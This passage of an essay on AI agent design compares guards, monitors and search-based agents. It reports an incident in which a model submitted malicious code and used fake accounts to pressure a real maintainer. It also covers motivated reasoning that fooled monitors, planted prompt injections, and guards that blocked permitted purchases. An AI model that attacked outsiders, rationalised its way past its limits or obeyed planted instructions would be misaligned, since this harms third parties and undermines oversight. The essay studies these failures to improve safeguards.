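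Here τ is the base distribution, which a network learned from human games, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of selection pressure from the section on extreme choices. The penalty weight λ sets how much score the agent must gain to justify departing from what people do. When λ is very large, the agent imitates people, and when λ is zero, it only maximizes the score.

If the scores are fixed, the solution is simple:

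chance of taking *a* is proportional to τ(a) · e^(score(a)/λ)

With the original evaluator on the server, a λ of 1,000 raises the chance of deleting the backups only from 5% to 7%. The chance is 60% when λ is 100 and nearly 100% when λ is 10.

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with Maia as the proposer. The constant *c* in the search formula, which multiplies the proposer's probabilities, serves as the penalty weight. Tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, but they found the exact form didn't matter much. The table shows results for the Maia network trained on games by 1900-rated players, with 50 search passes per move. Draws count as half a win.

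| Weight *c* | Human moves predicted | Win rate against Maia without search |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% |

As the weight falls, the program gets steadily stronger, while its predictions improve at first and then get worse. At a weight of 2, it beats plain Maia in most games and predicts people's moves slightly better. The pattern in Go was the same. Earlier researchers found that search hurts prediction, probably because they used the settings of a standard engine, which are meant for winning.

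Search may help predict players because people search too. Adding it improved predictions more for strong players than for weak ones, and more in slow games than in fast ones. For 1900-rated players, the gain was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and about 2 points in the slowest games.

The team also tested Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players give their orders at the same time. One agent with search played against six copies of the network that only imitated people, so a player no better than the imitators would have averaged 14.3% of the points. With λ at 0.1, the agent scored 21.1% and predicted human moves as well as the imitator did. Its score rose to 44.2% at 0.01 and peaked at 52.7% at 0.001, then fell to 46.9% at 0.00001. Search without any penalty scored about 46% and predicted human moves less well than search with λ at 0.001. Staying close to human habits apparently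 helps an agent win a game that depends on what the other players expect.

Designers can therefore sometimes build an agent that is strong and also acts in familiar ways, at least when they have millions of examples of human decisions. But these results are averages over ordinary moves, which can hide a rare disaster. The penalty limits that risk only if the scores have a limited range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by *R*, no action becomes more than e^(R/λ) times as likely as in the base distribution. An evaluator that greatly overrates one action makes *R* so large that the limit is useless.

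### Errors that differ from run to run

Games have clear rules, and the programs that play them do little besides choose moves. Language-model agents reason at length and take many steps, so the same agent can fail at a task in different ways each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

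error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten jobs many times, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agent A succeeds at every job in half its runs. Agent B always succeeds at five jobs and always fails at the other five. Both have an average error of 0.5. For A, bias² and variance are both 0.25, so variance makes up half the error and its error-incoherence is 50%. B's error-incoherence is 0% because its result on each job never varies. An owner who tests both agents once on each job therefore knows what B will do next time, but learns much less about A.

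Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run when asked about being disconnected.

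Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Telling models to reason for longer did not have this effect, and it made most models' errors slightly more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

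In another experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at reaching it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded from this that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This drew a lot of criticism. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* on LessWrong, RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. An extremely capable model that almost never fails could still have an error-incoherence near 100%. RobertM also argued that a deceptive model might behave well for as long as anyone was measuring it.

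Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, admitted that the paper's blog post was sloppy, and the team revised it. He replied that a deceptive model would consistently produce the wrong result and so would show up as bias. That is true only if the test elicits that behavior. He also defended the finding about length as extremely robust. Hägele and colleagues now describe the effect of model size as inconsistent.

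The finding about length may have a simpler explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long argument can make more answers look reasonable than a short one can, whichever model is answering. This would weaken conclusions about how models work, but someone trying to predict an agent would face the same variety of answers either way.

The right fix depends on the cause of the error. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of a warning it read much earlier, never look for the relevant information, or have the information and still choose badly. A developer could test for the first kind of failure by repeating the warning just before the decision and checking whether the agent chooses differently. The post predicts that repeating the warning would fix most of the inconsistent errors, but it reports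 no experiment.

Averaging reduces variance whatever its cause. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent can't average over irreversible actions such as deleting a folder, but it can generate many proposals before acting and choose the most common one. If it proposes clearing the cache 60% of the time, that action will win a majority of 101 proposals about 98% of the time. If the agent's most common proposal is a bad one, the same method would make it choose that action more reliably.

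### Do agents repeat their own actions?

Error-incoherence describes only failures, but *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) measured whether agents do the same thing when they get the same task again. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.87 for using the same software tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. The agents got 90.2% of tasks right when their choice of tools was very consistent and 61.2% when it was not. Differences in the inputs had no clear effect on success.

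That last result may not carry over to dangerous tools. On the server, two runs could both use the delete command, one on the cache and the other on the backups. A measure based only on which tools were used would rate these runs as identical.

Final results can be more stable than the steps that lead to them. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car touchscreen systems. In six test scenarios with five runs each, the agent never contradicted itself about whether a feature worked. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. The test was very small, but it shows why *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, as well as how the task ends.

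### What makes each design unpredictable

A proposer that draws its suggestions at random can surprise its owner even if nothing has changed. With the base distribution on the server, two runs would propose the same action only 44% of the time. Designers can avoid this by always taking the most typical action, but that action may still depend on how someone words the request. "Free 50 GB" might make clearing the cache the most typical action, while "free 50 GB now, the server is about to crash" might favour deleting something large. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording as a known problem, along with small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, which can change the choice when two suggestions are almost equally likely.

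Millidge expects learned responses to stay close to past behaviour. This depends on the new request resembling past requests in the features that affect the network's output, and the network's owner may judge resemblance by different features.

A compare-and-rank agent can change its action when a score changes slightly. Suppose a rule protects the backups, compressing the old logs would free 60 GB, and the audit logs take up 59 GB. The agent, still using the original evaluator, compresses the old logs. By the next day, the audit logs have grown to 61 GB, and it deletes them instead. Someone who had watched it on the first day would not have expected the deletion. The propose-and-check agent clears the cache on both days. A small change can switch its action too, since clearing the cache no longer passes the check if the cache shrinks from 51 GB to 49 GB. But it then turns to the next most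 typical action, compressing the old logs, which its owner could have guessed.

In chess, too, the versions of Maia and Leela that McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared were all worse at predicting human moves when the best two moves were almost equally good. The amount of search also affects which move an engine chooses. Stockfish chose the same move when looking 5 and 15 moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) in only 47% of positions, while the Maia networks for the weakest and strongest groups agreed in 65%. An owner who tests a searching agent on a slow computer may therefore see it act quite differently on a fast one.

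Some strong agents are unpredictable on purpose. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random. For example, a perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so its opponent can't predict the next move.

The penalty from Jacob and colleagues can make a ranking steadier, because a less typical action then needs a clear lead in score. To become more likely than a typical action *b*, an action *a* must outscore it by more than

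λ · log(τ(b)/τ(a))

With λ at 50, an agent that takes its most likely action would clear the cache unless deleting the audit logs freed more than about 145 GB, so a change from 59 GB to 61 GB would not affect its choice. But it would delete the backups if that freed more than about 179 GB, and deleting them frees 400 GB, so the backups would still need their own rule.

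## What a reviewer can see and stop

An owner who can't predict what an agent will do can still have a person or a program review each action before it happens.

In July 2026, a human reviewer stopped a serious attack by an AI model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated network, and had deliberately left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused it, according to the institute's first report,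 quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

The maintainer didn't need to know what other options the agent had considered. Reading the one change it proposed was enough.

### One action or a list

On the server, a propose-and-check agent might ask its owner to approve clearing the cache, predicting that this will free 55 GB and slow the applications for an hour. The owner only has to decide whether that is acceptable. A compare-and-rank agent with the original evaluator could show the owner its whole list: delete the backups (400), delete the audit logs (120), compress the old logs (60), and clear the cache (55).

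Anyone who reads that list can see that the evaluator is faulty and repair it before it does damage. The propose-and-check agent may have the same faulty evaluator, but its owner could approve cache-clearing for months without finding out. The fault becomes visible only when the agent proposes something harmful, and by then the owner may have stopped reading the proposals carefully.

The owner can't learn much about the agent's reasons from a score, though. To interpret a score of 400, the owner has to know that it means gigabytes and that the evaluator counts nothing else. A predicted consequence is easier to judge, and the owner can check later whether it came true. Designers can attach a prediction to each score on the list.

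The owner who sees only the cache proposal doesn't learn that compressing the logs would have been slightly better. The list includes that option but still leaves out anything the proposer never thought of, such as moving the old logs to another disk. A person who knows the server might suggest this, but a program that only approves or rejects proposals can't.

Reviewing a list of options also takes longer than reviewing one action. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a median of 196 turns in simulated runs that used their full budget. A person who spent a minute on each action would need over three hours to review one of these runs, and over 16 hours if every step came with five options. Nobody could read the results of an 800-pass tree search at every step. The owner could limit the review to the top few options,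 but most owners will want a program to do the routine reviewing and pass on only the doubtful cases.

### A guard that looks ahead

The simplest automatic reviewers judge whether an action looks dangerous now, so they can miss harm that appears later. For example, an agent setting up a Python project might change the version of Python that the whole computer uses. The project then runs, but other programs that need the old version stop working, and the owner may have to reinstall the system.

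Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, use this example to introduce a guard that predicts consequences. Before the task starts, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of policies and adds a general one, that every action must serve the task. The guard, SafePred, then works like this at each step:

1. **Propose.** The agent suggests one or more actions.
2. **Predict.** A second language model, the world model, reads the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and the proposed action. It describes what will change on the screen immediately, and how the action will affect the rest of the task. For example, the action might create an obstacle that nobody can undo.
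3. **Match.** The same model compares both predictions with the policies and lists any that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
4. **Decide.** If at least one action is under the risk limit, the agent carries out one of those. Otherwise, the guard explains the risk and suggests a safer approach, the agent revises its plan, and the process goes back to step 1.

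The long-term prediction is a short description in words. Chen and colleagues chose this over simulating many steps in a row because they consider long chains of predictions unreliable.

SafePred can check several candidate actions. It removes the risky ones and lets the agent choose among the rest, without ranking them. In the experiments, the agent proposed one action at a time and revised any that were rejected, so the whole system was a propose-and-check agent.

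In one case, the agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password, and the guard predicted that the agent would enter a made-up one, "password". After the guard explained the risk, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person. In another case, the agent was supposed to indent code, but a planted message on the screen told it to stop working, and it decided to give up. The guard told it to ignore the message and carry on, which shows that a reviewer may also need to reject a decision to do nothing.

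Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. They chose 100 tasks from the larger OS-Harm set in which the agent, working in ordinary desktop programs, might obey planted instructions or cause harm by its own mistakes. They also used WASP, where an attacker has planted instructions in GitHub or Reddit pages that the agent will read. The researchers compared SafePred with two kinds of prompt and with HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard that gives feedback but judges each action without predicting its effects.

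| Guard | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Prompt listing the policies | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent safer and helped it finish more tasks, but the evidence that it prevents *delayed* harm is weak. In 44 of the OS-Harm tasks, the main risk was delayed. The agent followed the policies in 41 of these with no guard, 41 with HarmonyGuard, and all 44 with SafePred, a difference of only three tasks. With a general safety prompt, the agent also followed the policies in all 44 but finished only one of the tasks, so an agent can follow every policy while completing almost none of its work.

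Much of SafePred's benefit may come from its advice. It was only slightly more accurate than HarmonyGuard at labeling individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe (90.6% against 89.5%). Without its explanation of the risk, the agent still followed the policies in all 44 long-term tasks but finished only seven. The full system uses nearly twice as many tokens as an unguarded agent and takes about three times as long to run.

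### Rejecting an action or ending the task

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a guard for phone agents, handles a rejected action more strictly. It first refuses any user request that is plainly malicious. Then, before each tap or swipe, a trained world model describes the screen that would follow, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the label is "unsafe", the task ends and the agent doesn't get a second try.

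The researchers tested it on 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones, with three models as the agent. The percentages below are calculated from the combined scores they report.

| Agent | Risky tasks completed, no guard | With SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

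SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions, but it also reduced the useful work done by the two stronger agents by about a quarter. Its training examples may be one reason for this reduction. Yu and colleagues describe an example in which the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the label for clicking the checkout button is "unsafe" because it leads to an unauthorized payment. A guard that learns from such examples will tend to stop purchases that the user asked for.

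If a guard ends the task at the first alarm, a single false alarm also makes a harmless task fail. SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions in the labeling test. If such errors were independent, a harmless task of 20 steps would have a 60% chance of at least one, so this kind of guard would stop most long tasks. If the guard instead sends the action back for revision, a false alarm only delays the task. But the guard then needs a limit on attempts, because an agent can keep revising until something harmful passes.

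The SeerGuard tests also show that a reviewer learns little about risk from the user's request alone. The danger was visible in the request in only 14 of the 150 risky tasks. In one of the others, the agent opened a photo-sharing app and found a planted instruction to buy 100 shares of Nvidia. With Qwen3-VL as the agent, screening requests reduced the share of risky tasks completed from 43% to 38%, while checking each action reduced it to 13%.

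The second stage is fairly fast, taking about 1.7 seconds per action. Tasks took slightly less time on average with the guard, because the ones it refused ended early. However, the world model correctly answered only 76% of yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would show, compared with 83% for people.

### Leaving the check to the agent

Both guards review every action. Designers could save time by instead giving the agent a simulator and letting it decide when to look ahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way around a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions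 were always right.

The models varied widely in how often they used the simulator. Llama 4 Maverick ran at least one simulation in 99.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 21%, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. The models were also given questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. On those questions, five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. When agents ran simulations, they misused about 15% of the results.

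Six of the nine models did worse when they had access to a perfect simulator, although it should have helped them or at least done no harm. Their success rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on average across four kinds of agent task. GPT-5 gained one point overall, although its success on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. Forcing agents to simulate before acting lowered average success on all four tasks.

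The agents that simulated most often tended to do worst. Harder tasks may explain part of this pattern, since they would cause both more simulation and more failure, but some agents also kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. Agents mostly used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. In the picture questions, where an agent had to describe what it wanted to see, a wrong guess could produce a convincing video of the wrong thing. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one, and choose the one that best fits the evidence.

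That advice favours comparing options, at least when an agent is trying to understand its situation. A propose-and-check agent can learn from a single simulation that its action seems to work, but not that it has misunderstood the situation.

A more basic safety problem with an optional check is that the agent may not use it when it is needed. If an agent used a perfect check at random in 21% of tasks, the check could prevent at most 21% of its accidents. Real agents probably do worse than random, because an agent that wrongly believes an action is harmless has no reason to check it. The experiment with forced simulation suggests that even a compulsory check may not help if the agent can misread the result. SafePred uses a fixed rule to determine whether the action is under the risk limit, so the agent can't explain away a warning.

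Qian and colleagues measured success but not harm, so forced simulation might still have prevented some harm. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the gains for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini suggest that better models may use a simulator better.

### When the check makes the same mistake

A compulsory check can still fail if it goes wrong in the same situations as the proposer. The risk is

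chance of a harmful action = chance that the agent proposes it × chance that the check misses it *when this agent proposes it*

Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of its decisions, and in testing the check misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two kinds of error are independent, a harmful action gets through in 0.1% of decisions. But the check may make the same mistakes as the agent, such as taking the only copy of a folder for a duplicate and allowing its deletion. If shared mistakes cause the check to miss 90% of the agent's harmful actions, one gets through in 0.9% of decisions, nine times the rate expected from testing. Designers should therefore test a check on harmful actions that their own agent proposes.

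The results for SeerGuard are mildly reassuring about building an agent and its check from the same model. SeerGuard's world model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, but it reduced completed risky tasks slightly more for the Qwen agent (by 71%) than for GPT-5.1 and Gemini (by 66% and 65%). When Yu and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen3-VL as a guard for itself, completed risky tasks fell from 43% to 14%, so the model rejected many actions it would otherwise have taken. However, it also refused 29% of the harmless tasks, compared with 17% for the trained guard, and it approved opening the stock-trading app after reading the planted instruction to buy Nvidia shares.

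When reviewing actions, a model can therefore recognize harm that it overlooks when acting as an agent. The AI Security Institute found the same gap when it investigated a much more serious case, the attack on the open-source project.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack with simulated responses, so nobody was at risk. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

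After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it.

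Asking the agent's own model about an action might have stopped many of these attacks, if something outside the agent had acted on the answer. But the answer depended on what the researchers asked and when. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would do harm, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task.

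The model also defended its mistake with bad arguments. It often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it took the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. All the plainly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

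A reviewer who relies on the agent's account may repeat these errors. In its original summary, Mythos 5 described real people with words such as "persona", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones before running their experiments. SafePred's world model takes in the agent's reasoning along with the screen, so a false claim that a target is simulated could influence its verdict. In SeerGuard's algorithm, the action check receives only the screen and the proposed action. The agent's reasoning therefore can't influence the check, even when it would correctly explain why an unusual action is safe.

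### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If that reasoning includes the alternatives they considered, a reviewer can learn much of what a ranked list would show, even when the agent proposes a single action.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that continued the attack mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of concern would therefore have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks.

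In some of its reasoning, Opus 5 did compare two possibilities. It listed the evidence for and against the project being part of the exercise, and noted that the maintainer's other work had no link to the test. A reviewer reading at that point would have had good grounds to stop the model. It investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and went ahead.

A false justification can be worse than none, because it can convince the monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A reviewer should therefore check each factual claim in the reasoning. For the open-source project, the reviewer could have asked the people who ran the test.

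Written reasoning was more useful for finding out why a model hadn't attacked. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges in which attacking an outsider was possible but not allowed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

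GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests that it is less safe than Opus 5.5, though the two would look equally safe from their actions alone. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did when it failed to create the accounts it needed. An agent that gives up an attack because it can't get an email address may go ahead once it has one. A list of scores could also hide this difference, since an impractical plan and a forbidden one might both score low.

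The reasons are only a rough guide, because many runs mixed several of them. The newer Claude models also wrote that they might be in a test of their behaviour far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have written and acted differently than they would in ordinary use.

Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that they could not independently verify what the models wrote. The experiments on rhymes and Sokoban showed that a network can plan, and even choose between alternatives, without writing any of it down, so a reviewer who finds only one option in the reasoning can't conclude that the model considered only one. A model that answers immediately leaves no reasoning to read.

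## What happens in novel situations

A guard that learned from the same past cases as the agent can fail along with it in a new situation. Suppose the company moves its server to a new storage system, and another program starts keeping customers' uploads in the cache folder until it has processed them. The folder now holds the only copy of some of those files. The agent has the repaired evaluator, which penalizes data loss, but its world model was trained only on the old server.

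The propose-and-check agent sees a full disk and proposes clearing the cache. Its world model predicts that this will free 55 GB and destroy nothing, because that is what always happened before. The proposal passes the check, so the agent clears the cache, which deletes the uploads.

The compare-and-rank agent also considers a command that came with the new storage system. The world model has almost no data on this command but predicts that it will free 300 GB without any loss. If the prediction is right, the agent has found a much better solution than the familiar ones, and the propose-and-check agent would never have considered it. If the command frees the space by deleting the backups, the agent has destroyed them because the prediction was wrong.

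### When to trust a first idea

Psychologists disagreed for decades about how far to trust experts' intuition. Gary Klein, whose fire commanders usually acted on their first idea, admired it, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it goes wrong. When Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to map their disagreement, they found that they mostly agreed. In their view, skilled intuition develops only under two conditions:

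- The surroundings are regular enough to provide reliable cues.
- The person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

A building that is about to collapse probably gives some early sign, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn to notice it. Stock prices give no such sign, because if public information could predict a price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political events don't either, and highly educated experts with years of experience were no better at forecasting them than untrained newspaper readers.

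In some regular environments, people and AI agents learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. Similarly, an agent that trains on the server's original evaluator gets prompt and consistent feedback, and learns from it to delete backups.

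Even a real expert does not meet the second condition in a novel situation. One example in the paper is a crew fighting a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports have damaged heat shielding. Expertise is also more uneven than it looks from outside. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. A thousand successful cleanups on the old server are therefore only weak evidence that the first cleanup on the new server will succeed.

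Experts can't judge an intuition by how sure they feel, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at how regular the environment is and what chance the person had to learn its regularities. Designers can check both for a proposer if they know what it trained on.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

A first idea can also keep people from finding a better one. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave chess players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. In a well-known version, the familiar solution is a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The players had to find the quickest checkmate, but once they had noticed the smothered mate, they seemed unable to see a faster one. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the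 Einstellung Effect in Chess*, they found the faster mate on a board where the experimenters had moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

This is the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set. It lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations below them in skill. The best players were the least affected. In an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, only 11% of the solutions that players chose were the best one when the familiar idea was available. In a second group, where the familiar idea had been ruled out, 69% of the players found the best solution.

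Looking for alternatives doesn't necessarily help. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) recorded where expert chess players looked. The players' first idea drew their eyes toward information that fitted it, even while they believed they were searching for something else. An agent can show the same bias when it checks its choice, and the agents that Qian and colleagues tested mostly used their simulator to confirm a guess. Designers could copy the trick with the bishop by forbidding the first proposal and asking the proposer for another.

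The effect has a limit that matters for safety. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) compared positions where the familiar move was good but not the best with positions where it was a blunder. Some experts chose the good move, but none chose the blunder, and most novices avoided it too. This suggests that people who check their first idea can still reject a disastrous option even when they overlook a better one. But these players could work out what the blunder would lead to because they knew the rules of chess, and the agent on the new server can't do that for the cache folder.

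### Chess without search

Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, but a new position can still be of a familiar kind. The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's evaluations handle such positions well. Without looking ahead, the largest one reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only about 1% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training. Stockfish solved 99.8%.

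Against other programs, the same network's rating was only 2299, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. But people also tend to resign when they are losing badly, which programs don't, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, gives clearer evidence of trouble. The smallest network's rating there was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

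In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied this weakness more closely. They trained a network of the same size as the largest one to name Stockfish's best move, after removing from its training data every position that can arise only when a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then tested it on kinds of positions it had never seen.

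| Positions | Legal moves | Moves among Stockfish's ten best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 94% |
| Puzzles with extra promoted pieces | 99.6% | 93% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96% | 89% |
| Real games with more pieces of one type than usual | 97% | 43% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90% | 14% |

(The third row is less impressive than it looks. A starting position has about twenty legal moves, so a random one would be among the best ten about half the time.)

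The network nearly always made legal moves, even on absurd boards, but on some of those boards it no longer distinguished good moves from bad ones. This failure is hard for a reviewer to catch because the proposals still look normal. A check that only confirms a command is valid and permitted would pass most of them.

The rules of chess are the same on an absurd board, so a program that searches can still calculate where its moves lead. In full games of Fischer random chess, the network was weaker than programs that search. Search also helps on ordinary boards when the first idea is unreliable. Ruoss and colleagues found that AlphaZero solved 56% of the puzzles with its proposer alone and 96% with 400 search passes. For Leela, the figures were 89% and 99.6%. So when the world model is accurate, comparing options by looking ahead is an advantage in difficult or unfamiliar positions.

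### Opponents that look for blind spots

A program that searches can have a major blind spot even when it knows the rules perfectly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Much like AlphaZero, KataGo uses a network to guide a tree search. The researchers trained an opponent purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured.

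The opponent plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. Yet KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. More search reduced KataGo's losses but did not eliminate them.

| KataGo's search passes per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
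| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. With 4,096 passes, KataGo is already much stronger than any human in normal play, and ten million passes take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

The search probably fails because it relies on the network that has the blind spot. The proposer doesn't suggest the moves that would save the ring, and the evaluator scores the position as safe. The search detects the danger only if it happens to follow the right line all the way to the capture. This is like a check that shares the agent's errors, except that the mistake affects thousands of evaluations instead of one.

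KataGo's developer then added ring positions to a small share of its training games. The original opponent soon failed to win any of 50 games against an updated version. But after the opponent trained further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 passes and 17.5% at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to repair the weakness. They tested three defenses against newly trained opponents, with the defended program making 65,536 passes per move:

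| Defense | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against ever-improving opponents | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

More search did nearly eliminate some attacks. Another opponent won 81% of its games against the second defense at 512 passes per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed opponent took fairly few resources. But each defense covered only the versions of the trick it had trained on, and new versions that look almost the same to a human player still worked.

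These win rates come from opponents that looked for the agent's weaknesses, so they greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary new situation, such as a full disk, would defeat a searching agent. They are more relevant to an agent that reads web pages or email, where someone may be trying to mislead it. They also show that a good record is weak evidence that an agent has no serious weaknesses. KataGo had beaten strong players for years, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it to analyze their games, before anyone found the ring trick.

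### When the world model is wrong

In chess and Go, an agent knows exactly what each move does. Most other agents have to learn what their actions do, and their predictions are worst where they have the least experience. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey of world models that the planner's search determines which parts of the world model matter most. An agent that considers only typical actions mostly uses its world model where it is accurate, while an agent that searches widely also relies on the model's predictions about unfamiliar actions.

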